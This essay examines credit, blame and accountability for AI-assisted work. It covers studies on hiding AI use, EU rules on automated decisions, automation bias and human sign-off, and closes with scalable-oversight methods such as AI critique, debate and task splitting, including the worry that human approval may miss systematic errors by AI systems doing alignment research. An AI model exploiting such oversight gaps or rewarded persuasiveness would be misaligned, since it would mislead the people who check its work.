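A rule that someone must understand the work can be enforced without evidence of who or what produced it. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", specific decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. For a peer reviewer, these could include the final recommendation and the assessment of the paper's novelty and weaknesses. ICML could have asked a flagged reviewer to defend their main criticism in a short call. This would have been a better test of whether the review was worth keeping, though it wouldn't have shown whether the reviewer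 had broken the ban.

For the engineer's payment code, a log might show that the file with the 190 unread lines was open for 40 seconds. That would be good evidence that nobody had read them properly. If the file had been open for an hour, the engineer might have been reading it or away from the desk. A colleague could find out more by asking the engineer what the code does when a bank fails to confirm a payment.

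## How people assign credit and blame, and why they hide AI use

People who admit they used AI often get less credit for good work but seldom get less blame for bad work.

### Why blame is easier to earn than credit

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), trace this difference to what credit and blame each require. A person can deserve blame for harm they never intended if they were reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, they must have made an effort, shown talent or sacrificed something. A language model reduces the effort and skill that writing takes, but its user still has a duty to take care before publishing. A user can therefore be fully to blame for publishing a model's false accusation, but has earned little of the praise for publishing its excellent essay.

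They expect this to produce "achievement gaps" at work. As more people supervise models, a company may get many useful results that none of its staff can claim as an achievement, though they would still be blamed for failures. For example, colleagues of the engineer who signed for 400 lines of payment code may credit the model if the code works, but they will blame the engineer if the code charges customers twice.

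The argument is convincing about writing, but checking also takes effort and skill. By the same standard, a user who spends a day testing a model's code deserves credit for the testing. The asymmetry between credit and blame should be greatest for people who neither write the work nor check it, and they have the least reason to object.

### An experiment in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the idea on 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. In some versions, Robin had written the post without AI. In others, Robin had used a standard language model or a personalised one further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out either to help many people or to contain harmful disinformation, and participants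 rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

The table gives the differences in points. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, meaning each difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
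|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 (0.74) | +14.3 (0.58) | +11.4 (0.67) |
| United States | −24.7 (0.96) | +17.6 (0.68) | +5.5 (0.33)* |
| China | −11.8 (0.59) | +5.1 (0.26)* | −3.1 (0.20)* |
| Singapore | No usable data | +17.6 (0.68) | No usable data |

In all three countries that had a comparison with no AI, participants gave Robin less credit for work done with a standard model. Using the model did not clearly reduce the blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more for using AI.

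Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as with no AI. Participants apparently gave Robin credit for the work behind the earlier writing, even though the model wrote the new post. Personalisation made little difference to blame, except that Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model. That difference was no longer clear once Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

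Participants gave more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI, so AI use can't be the only cause of the gap. Earp and colleagues warn that credit and blame were measured on different scales, so comparing them directly is risky. The better evidence for the asymmetry is that AI use lowered credit on one scale without lowering blame on the other.

In every version of the experiment, Robin only skimmed the post, so the results can't show whether careful checking would have restored the lost credit. The experiment also took place in the summer of 2023, when chatbots were still new to many people.

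People seem to place little of the blame on the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a person and an AI in the same scenario. In one version, participants rated blame for the same role at 94 out of 100 when the person played it and 25 when the AI did.

### How much credit people give an AI

*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner. The partner was a colleague for about half of them and an AI system for the rest. They decided how to credit the partner for each of 18 contributions, on a scale from no mention to sole authorship.

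The credit participants gave an AI depended heavily on what it contributed. On average, they thought it deserved no credit for correcting spelling, an acknowledgement for checking facts or reorganising a text, second authorship for adding new ideas, and equal authorship for turning a person's notes into a coherent text.

People usually gave an AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. They treated a colleague who wrote half the text as an equal author, but an AI that did so as only a second author. When the partner wrote everything, they treated a colleague as the sole author, but treated an AI as the main author and left some of the credit with its user. The credit they gave an AI and a colleague did not clearly differ for adding ideas or pulling notes together.

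Initiative affected credit only for the AI. Participants gave it more credit for writing a complete text unprompted than for doing so on request, probably because they saw the request as part of their own contribution. Some also said that only a person can take responsibility. One had often followed up with authors after reading their work and wanted a human to contact.

Some participants' answers also depended on whether a person had checked the AI's work. One would never give an AI more than half the credit if a person had directed and reviewed its work, but would name it as the main author if the person had published its text without reading it.

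These employees kept more credit for themselves when they worked with an AI than when they worked with a colleague. Robin's judges gave an AI user less credit than someone who had worked without AI. Both judgments can be reasonable because the comparisons differ, but a writer and a reader could easily disagree about how much credit the writer deserves. The participants in He and colleagues' study were also judging imaginary cases, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

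### The AI ghostwriter effect

People may keep an AI's name off a text even when they don't feel the text is theirs. In July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to publish four postcards from New York on a website (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited a text by GPT-3, an early language model, chose one of three such texts, or were simply given one.

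Participants mostly felt that the generated texts belonged to the AI, but when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any given method. One explained that people would be offended to think the sender "couldn't be bothered". Training the model on a person's own writing mattered to most of Robin's judges, but here it made no clear difference to how much participants felt the text was theirs. A sample of 30 could easily have missed a modest effect.

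In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues repeated the test with 96 people, who chose the author from a menu that included "AI". This time, 71 named the AI. When they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the text, 79 credited a human ghostwriter.

The large increase suggests that many people had left the AI out because the blank field did not remind them of it. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain all of the change. Still, adding an option to a form is an easy way to get more disclosure.

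This second experiment was the team's own replication, and independent replications are hard to find. More recent evidence is consistent with the finding. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people who are willing to disclose AI use do not necessarily feel proud of the work or feel that they own it. Some respondents would disclose if they could explain how little the AI had done, but feared that a simple label would suggest they "didn't do any work".

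### What disclosure costs

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want journals to require authors to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to attach the prompts and the output. They did this for their own article, which they had planned with help from ChatGPT. Authors who follow their example may be penalized for it.

Disclosing AI use made people trust the user less in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by 16 per cent when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20 per cent when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and fell further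 when somebody else exposed the AI use.

The penalty may be smaller where using AI is normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, with labels that randomly varied the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (effect size 0.07), but the engineers rated the same code lower when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

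Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9 per cent less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98 per cent of the participants used AI to write code.

This is good evidence that the penalty depends on the audience, but it doesn't show that the penalty will disappear everywhere. Schilke and Reimann found that it was smaller among people with favourable views of technology but didn't vanish. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message above the code.

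AI systems that review papers can also penalize disclosed AI use. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every system tested gave a paper a lower rating when the paper said that AI had done all the work. Some also lowered the rating when the paper said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Authors who expect such a reviewer have a reason to understate what the AI did.

Some people use AI less when others can see it, even if that makes their work worse. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. The freelancers knew that an evaluator would help decide who was invited back for better-paid work, and that the evaluator had been told to consider only their likely accuracy.

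Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. The workers worried most about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment.

Their fear was justified. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid each one according to their partner's accuracy. The raters still marked people down for relying on AI, and penalised three extra uses of its advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

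### Private use in Chinese newsrooms

Ye discusses a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues, who interviewed managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but mostly kept it to themselves because colleagues might think them lazy, careless about editing or less professional.

Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide how they work and see only each other's finished work. A journalist who uses AI to summarise interviews may not realise that half the office does the same. The newsroom then can't agree on which uses are harmless and which need an editor's check, and one journalist may miss a fault in a model's translations that another has already found.

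Freelancers have a further reason to hide AI use, because public reviews and platform scores affect whether they get more work, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026). People can also feel pressure to hide bad experiences with AI. One lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would not tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI".

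### When concealment pays

A simple calculation shows why an otherwise honest person might not disclose their AI use. Suppose a writer who hides it gets 100 points of credit if nobody finds out, and one who discloses it gets 80, a loss close to Robin's in Britain. The other numbers are invented. A writer who hides it has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and ending up with −100, because they lose the credit and damage their reputation. Hiding it therefore earns 90 points on average, 10 more than disclosing it.

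Disclosure always gives 80 points. Concealment gives 100 points 95 per cent of the time and −100 points 5 per cent of the time, an average of 90. In general, concealment pays when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosure

Here a person loses 200 points if exposed, and 5 per cent of that is 10, which is less than the 20 points lost by disclosing. The table shows how changes to the rule affect the choice.

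| Rule | Disclose | Conceal and stay hidden | Conceal and be exposed | Chance of exposure | Average from concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | −100 | 5% | 90 |
| Disclosure costs less | 95 | 100 | −100 | 5% | 90 |
| More checks | 80 | 100 | −100 | 15% | 70 |
| Heavier punishment | 80 | 100 | −400 | 5% | 75 |
| Disclosed AI use means disqualification | 0 | 100 | −100 | 5% | 90 |

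Disclosure becomes the better choice in the second, third and fourth rows. Under a rule like the Nebula Awards', which disqualifies anyone who admits using AI, hiding AI use is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent.

Heavier punishment is the easiest change to write into a rule, but it also falls on people who honestly forgot what the AI did and people who are wrongly accused. Additional checks are fairer if they include questions about the work, because detectors often miss text that a person wrote and AI edited.

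Reducing the penalty for disclosing AI use seems the best option where an institution controls that penalty. A journal can promise not to reject papers for permitted uses of AI. It could also withhold the disclosure from reviewers until they have scored the paper, but they might then not look closely at the parts most likely to contain a model's mistakes.

Asking people to disclose their AI use in more detail could help or hurt them. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports a crowdfunding experiment in which people judged a project's creator more competent when the disclosure was more explicit, which made them more willing to pledge money. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, a detailed disclosure lowered trust but a one-line disclosure did not. Backers may take a full explanation as a sign of competence, while news readers may see more things that could have gone wrong.

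Schilke and Reimann found that compulsory disclosure doesn't remove the penalty. It does, however, make silence a breach of the rules. Anyone who wants to hide their AI use must lie if asked directly. If lying bothers the writer as much as losing 15 points would, concealment is worth only 75 points and disclosure is the better choice. Conscience, which the calculation otherwise leaves out, presumably explains why many people disclose even when concealment would score higher.

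Writers may also gain less from hiding AI use as it becomes more common. If readers start to suspect everyone who says nothing about AI, a writer who stays silent might get 85 points instead of 100, and concealment would average about 76 points. But writers who used no AI would also lose those 15 points, unless they could prove they hadn't used it.

### Whether readers may value human effort

One objection is that readers have a right to value human effort, so a lower rating after disclosure need not be a bias that institutions should correct. Someone who receives a postcard from a friend may care more that the friend took the trouble to write than about the prose. Hiding the AI's part deceives that reader about the effort they value.

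Readers also seem to want to know whether AI helped write the news. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed disclosures, even though these reduced trust. Both short and detailed disclosures led participants to check sources more often, which is a sensible response.

The objection is much weaker when readers only want a good result. Almog's evaluators were paid for accuracy and could already see how accurate each worker had been with the AI's help, so they were probably wrong to mark people down for using it. If two versions of a program have passed the same checks, a manager who needs working code has little reason to prefer the one that took longer to write.

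Effort is also an unreliable sign of how much a person shaped the work. *What Makes Creation Human?* argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps they carry out. On this view, someone who writes dozens of prompts but accepts whatever direction the system suggests can have less claim to authorship than someone who rejects that direction with a single well-judged instruction.

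An institution can therefore stop its own staff from penalising permitted uses of AI, but it shouldn't hide those uses from readers who care about them. Some of those readers will think less of the work, so people will still have a reason to hide AI use, and the institution will need enough checks that hiding it isn't worth the risk.

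## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

An AI system may recommend whether a bank should lend to someone, what diagnosis a hospital should give or how a government office should rule on a benefits claim, and a person may then approve the recommendation. The people affected have much less choice about these decisions than readers have about AI-written stories, which they can stop reading. If the decision is wrong, somebody has to explain it, correct it and perhaps compensate the people harmed.

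Suppose a baker applies to a bank for a €20,000 loan to replace an oven. The bank's scoring system, which it bought from a software company, recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer approves the recommendation, unaware that the system has counted the debt of someone else with the same name. Officers may override the system, but each handles 120 applications a day, or one every four minutes, and must justify every override to a manager in writing.

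### When a human counts as involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One of the law's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

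The word "solely" leaves companies an obvious loophole, since a bank can pay someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The baker's loan officer has the authority and probably the competence. But nobody can examine a credit history properly in four minutes, so the bank would struggle to show that the officer considered the relevant data. A regulator could learn more about this from the officer's workload than from the signature.

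Having a human make the final decision may not be enough, even if they do their job. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. When the woman asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

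The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The CJEU worried that, under a narrower reading, the credit agency SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

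The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the exceptions, and the judges left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring provides one.

The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 98 per cent of low scorers is surely covered, but one that refuses 60 per cent might not be. The ruling's application to the baker is also less certain, because her bank runs the scoring system itself. The court's broad definition of a decision fits her case well, but its argument about the gap fits less well, since her bank cannot claim that another company holds the explanation unless the software company has kept the system's workings secret.

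Statistics on how often officers follow the system would not settle the matter either. An officer who approves everything unread and one who studies each file but always agrees both score zero on Douer and Meyer's measure of human influence.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

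These duties would help the baker, especially if a regulator decided that four minutes per application makes oversight impossible, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as decisions about public benefits. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that these uses also include credit assessment. The date for diagnostic software that counts as a high-risk medical device is 2 August 2028.

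Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a developer put a system on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design, and the developer can keep selling the same model. The baker's bank could therefore use an unchanged scoring system for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so people who claim benefits will eventually have better protection than people who apply for bank loans.

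Before the amendment, organisations also had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, has not been postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the articles that define those are postponed, so it is unclear whether the baker could use it today.

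Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, although it may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, an amendment proposed by the European Commission would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. As of December 2026, the baker can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

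### How often people accept wrong advice

Both laws assume that a competent person with enough authority will often notice when a system is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this on 27 radiologists, who rated breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. After ten X-rays with correct suggestions, they rated 40 more, 12 of which had a wrong suggestion.

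| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of those errors may have been their own, since they also misread some X-rays when the suggestion was right. A real system would make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, so its users might be less alert to them.

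Explaining the system's advice seems to help only a little. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had driven the prediction, so they could have noticed that the model had relied on the wrong parts. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

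Training is not a complete solution either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those given only correct advice by a language model scored 84.9 per cent, while those given errors in half of their cases scored 73.3 per cent.

People without professional expertise may be more trusting. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave more than 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. Participants accepted roughly three-quarters of the wrong answers they looked at. They overruled the assistant more often when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, which is some evidence that accountability can improve checking. But a loan officer rarely gets such feedback, because the bank never finds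 out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Despite these results, AI advice may still do more good than harm. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, an ordinary model without explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points. If the experiment's figures held in practice, the advice would improve diagnosis overall as long as fewer than about one prediction in five came from a model as bad as the biased one. People were also no more likely to follow an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert in three Dutch experiments on public decisions, one of them with civil servants (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*).

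The results show that a signature is weak evidence that the signer would have caught a mistake. They also make it harder to blame the loan officer alone, because many competent people would probably have approved the same refusal.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in the loan officer's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

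One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell.

The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion considered only those. Elish argues that automation helped cause the mistakes. The autopilot did most of the flying, so pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and the autopilot handed control back to them when the instruments were least reliable.

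A loan officer does not face an emergency like that, but the bank has designed a job that consists almost entirely of agreeing with the system, and it expects the officer to judge alertly and independently whenever the system is wrong. If the bank dismisses the officer over the baker's loan, the next officer will have the same four minutes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make matters worse. A government can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision, and so adopt a system it might otherwise have had to abandon. When the system fails, the agency and the developer can blame the official.

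Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. That burden belongs with the agency, which could test its officials with some deliberately wrong recommendations, much as Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists, and publish how many the officials caught.

The argument is less persuasive as a reason to remove human reviewers from systems already in use. Even the least experienced radiologists were right about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some patients would lose that protection if nobody looked at their X-rays, and someone has to hear appeals.

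### One person responsible, or several

One response to a wrong decision is to hold a single human fully responsible for it. *What Makes Creation Human?* provides much of the reasoning for this by basing authorship on answerability. It argues that a human must answer for a work even when people, models, data and platforms may all have shaped it and the technology may be hard to understand. However, the paper is about creative work and does not claim that one person should bear all the blame.

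The case is at least as strong for decisions. The baker needs someone who can tell her about the debt, listen when she says it is not hers, and reverse the refusal. If the bank names one person for this, nobody can send her elsewhere. That person also has a strong reason to check the file, because they cannot share the blame with a machine.

The main danger is scapegoating. The same paper distinguishes between being technically able to intervene in a system and doing so with adequate information, good reasons and proper authority. The loan officer can click "override", but does not know how the system matched the debt to the baker and has no time to find out. Making the officer fully responsible would not change this, and it would give the bank a reason to leave things as they are, because employing one officer to take the blame costs less than employing enough officers to read the files.

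The alternative is to divide responsibility among the user, the organisation that deploys the system and the developer, according to what each could control. The software company chose to match debts by name without checking dates of birth. The bank set the workload and made it troublesome to override the system. The officer might have noticed an unfamiliar address in the file. Each party would answer for its own part and so have a reason to fix what it is best placed to fix. The AI Act similarly requires developers to make oversight possible and the organisations that use their systems to assign suitable people to it.

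The weakness of this approach is that each party may say another is responsible. The woman in the SCHUFA case had this problem. The agency told her that lenders made the decisions, but the lenders did not know how it had calculated her score. The baker could easily have the same experience with the officer, the bank and the software company.

Liability law can leave gaps too. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to make developers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because of faulty diagnostic software may then have a claim against its developer. But the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, not purely financial losses like a refused loan, so the baker would need another legal ground.

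The two positions are easier to reconcile if answering to the baker is treated separately from sharing the cost. One party should explain and correct the whole decision. That should normally be the bank, because it chose the system, set the workload and can change the result. The GDPR largely works this way, as its duties fall on the organisation that controls the data rather than on the employee who handles it. The bank can then recover money from the software company if the matching was defective, or discipline the officer if they ignored an obvious warning.

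Some courts already let a victim recover the full loss from any one of several joint wrongdoers, who then argue among themselves about their shares. The bank might have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistake, but that seems a fair risk because the bank chose the developer. A more serious problem is that the bank could accept responsibility in public and still blame the officer internally.

### Checkpoints for the baker's loan

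Even when everyone knows which organisation is responsible for a decision, it may be that nobody there made the judgment behind it. Ye calls this an unowned judgment. In the baker's case, the judgment was that she was unlikely to repay. The system produced it, and the officer who is formally responsible for it decided only that the recommendation looked normal.

Ye proposes judgment ownership checkpoints for peer review and journalism, but the idea is easy to apply to a loan decision. The bank would name a person for each important judgment, and that person would have to understand it, endorse it, defend it if the baker objects and correct it if it is wrong.

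| Judgment | Who owns it | What they must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a reasonable guide to small businesses like the baker's | Head of credit risk | What data the system uses and how often it is wrong about such businesses |
| The bank should normally refuse applicants below the cut-off | Credit committee | Why the cut-off is where it is and how many good borrowers it turns away |
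| The information behind this score is about this applicant | Loan officer | Which debts the system counted and how the officer knows that they are hers |
| Refusing this loan is right | Loan officer | The main reasons, and what would have changed the answer |
| The refusal should stand after a complaint | A second officer with the power to reverse it | Why the baker's objection does or does not change the result |

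The third checkpoint could have caught the mistake, because the officer would have had to find out whose debt it was. The table also keeps the officer from answering for the choice of system or the cut-off, which senior staff control. That makes scapegoating harder, though not impossible.

Checkpoints take time. Suppose the system recommends refusing 30 of an officer's 120 daily applications, and a proper check of each refusal takes 20 minutes. Checking the refusals would take ten hours and handling the other 90 applications would take six hours, so the bank would need two officers instead of one. If it kept one officer and added a form with five boxes to sign, the form would not increase the amount of checking.

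The officer may also simply repeat the system's reasons. Clinicians who saw explanations were not clearly better at resisting a biased model, so reciting an explanation is a poor test of independent judgment. The bank could instead have officers assess some applications before they see the recommendation. This would show whether they can reach their own judgment and how often it differs from the system's.

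Ye does not think checkpoints require a record of every prompt and revision, and warns that detailed records can turn into surveillance of workers. The bank would need to keep only a short note of what the officer checked. Ye also wants procedures for repairing mistakes, which for the baker would mean removing the debt from her file and reconsidering her application. The bank should also look for other applicants whose debts the system has mixed up, because an error in matching names probably affects more than one person.

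### What carries over from the rules for works

The most useful practice to borrow from scientific authorship is questioning people directly about their work. A hiring committee can ask a mathematician to explain a proof, and a regulator can ask a loan officer to explain a refusal. ICMJE also expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part of the work. This carries over too, because the baker's bank needs to know who is responsible for its score, its cut-off and its files. But scientists accept accountability in return for a byline. The loan officer gets no comparable credit for a good decision, so the bank has to provide time and job security instead.

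The Linux kernel's sign-off rule attaches a name to every change, and a second person reads it. Banks and hospitals could copy both practices. They should be more careful about copying the rule that the submitter takes full responsibility, because the loan officer, unlike a volunteer developer, cannot choose to take on less work. Maintainers can also remove a bad patch fairly easily, whereas the baker may have lost her business by the time the bank reverses its refusal, and a late cancer diagnosis may be impossible to put right.

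Copyright registration examines a work in parts, and the checkpoints do the same for a decision. The other rules of registration work badly for decisions. The *de minimis* threshold exempts AI material that is too small to matter, but the mistaken debt decided the outcome even though it was only one line in the baker's file. Disclaimers are even less suitable, because the bank cannot disclaim the score and stand behind the rest of the refusal the way an artist can exclude a generated background and claim the rest of the picture.

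Like the awards that ban AI, Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions, though with exceptions. Writers competing for a Nebula may hide the AI's part in their work, but a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to exaggerate the human's part, much as a copyright applicant does. Searching for traces of AI would be pointless because the bank readily admits using it. The regulator needs evidence that a person really took part in the decision, such as the time officers spent on each file, the cases in which they overrode the AI, and what happened to those who did.

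Prizes also differ from the bank's decisions in who suffers from a mistake. If a jury wrongly gives an award to an AI-assisted game, it can withdraw the prize and give it to another studio. A wrong refusal by the bank mainly harms the baker, not the people who run its system, and the baker had no say in how they divided the work.

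## When people cannot check the work alone: scalable oversight

The loan officer could have found out whose debt it was with twenty minutes and the right file, but more time doesn't always help. An AI system may write a proof that none of the available experts can follow, or produce reports faster than anyone can read them. Sign-off depends on the signer being able to judge the work, and in these cases the signer can't.

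Suppose a company is training a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It needs to judge whether each of 200,000 answers is good enough for the model to learn from. At five minutes an answer, the company's four pharmacists would need more than two years to grade them all, and some answers concern combinations of drugs that none of the pharmacists has seen.

Hiring more pharmacists would help with the quantity but not with the unfamiliar combinations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) emphasises difficulty, using "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models that are smarter than people. Bodkin and colleagues expect quantity to overwhelm reviewers first.

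Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss what could go wrong if AI systems took over research into making AI safe. Much of that research is hard to supervise, and they argue that on such tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness". They worry most about systematic errors that nobody detects. Researchers who make unrelated mistakes will sometimes contradict one another, which is a reason to recheck their work, but if one system makes the same mistake in fifty studies, the studies will agree. Even if each study is sound, someone may combine them into a wrong conclusion.

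### Critique, debate, task splitting and automatic grading

Researchers have proposed several ways to make limited human judgment go further. In AI-written critique, one model answers the patient's question, and a second model lists possible faults and the sentence where each appears. The pharmacist checks whether the faults are real and how serious they are, then grades the answer. This is much quicker than searching for faults unaided, but the pharmacist may not look beyond the list. In the example of the program with 50 faults, the human and the AI checker together still missed eight.

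How the critic presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI assistant to help them check facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A critic for the pharmacists should therefore probably show the relevant page of the drug's data sheet and leave the verdict to them.

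Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models defend opposite answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments until they reach a point that a person can check. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. For example, one model might cite a trial to argue that a patient can take two drugs together, and the other might reply that the trial excluded people with kidney disease, which this patient has. A pharmacist judging the debate would only have to look up whom the trial excluded, rather than research the combination.

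Debate depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. If they aren't, training rewards whichever model is more persuasive. Some early evidence supports debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about a text they could not see. The judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after following a debate between two models that could see the text. But these judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote to them, and it is harder to help someone who lacks the training to understand a quotation.

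Task splitting divides a judgment that is too hard to make at once into parts that people can check. To judge whether an answer about a drug combination is safe, for example, a person might ask whether the cited trial exists, whether it found what the answer claims, whether it included patients like the one being treated, and whether the advice follows. A person decides how to divide the question, checks some or all of the parts, and judges whether together the parts settle the original question. Bowkis and colleagues mention splitting as one way to give models better feedback on tasks that are hard to supervise.

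Small error rates add up when a task has many parts. If a judgment depends on 20 parts and each check is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82 per cent. The way the task was divided into parts can also be wrong, and nobody had ruled that out in the deletion-channel proof.

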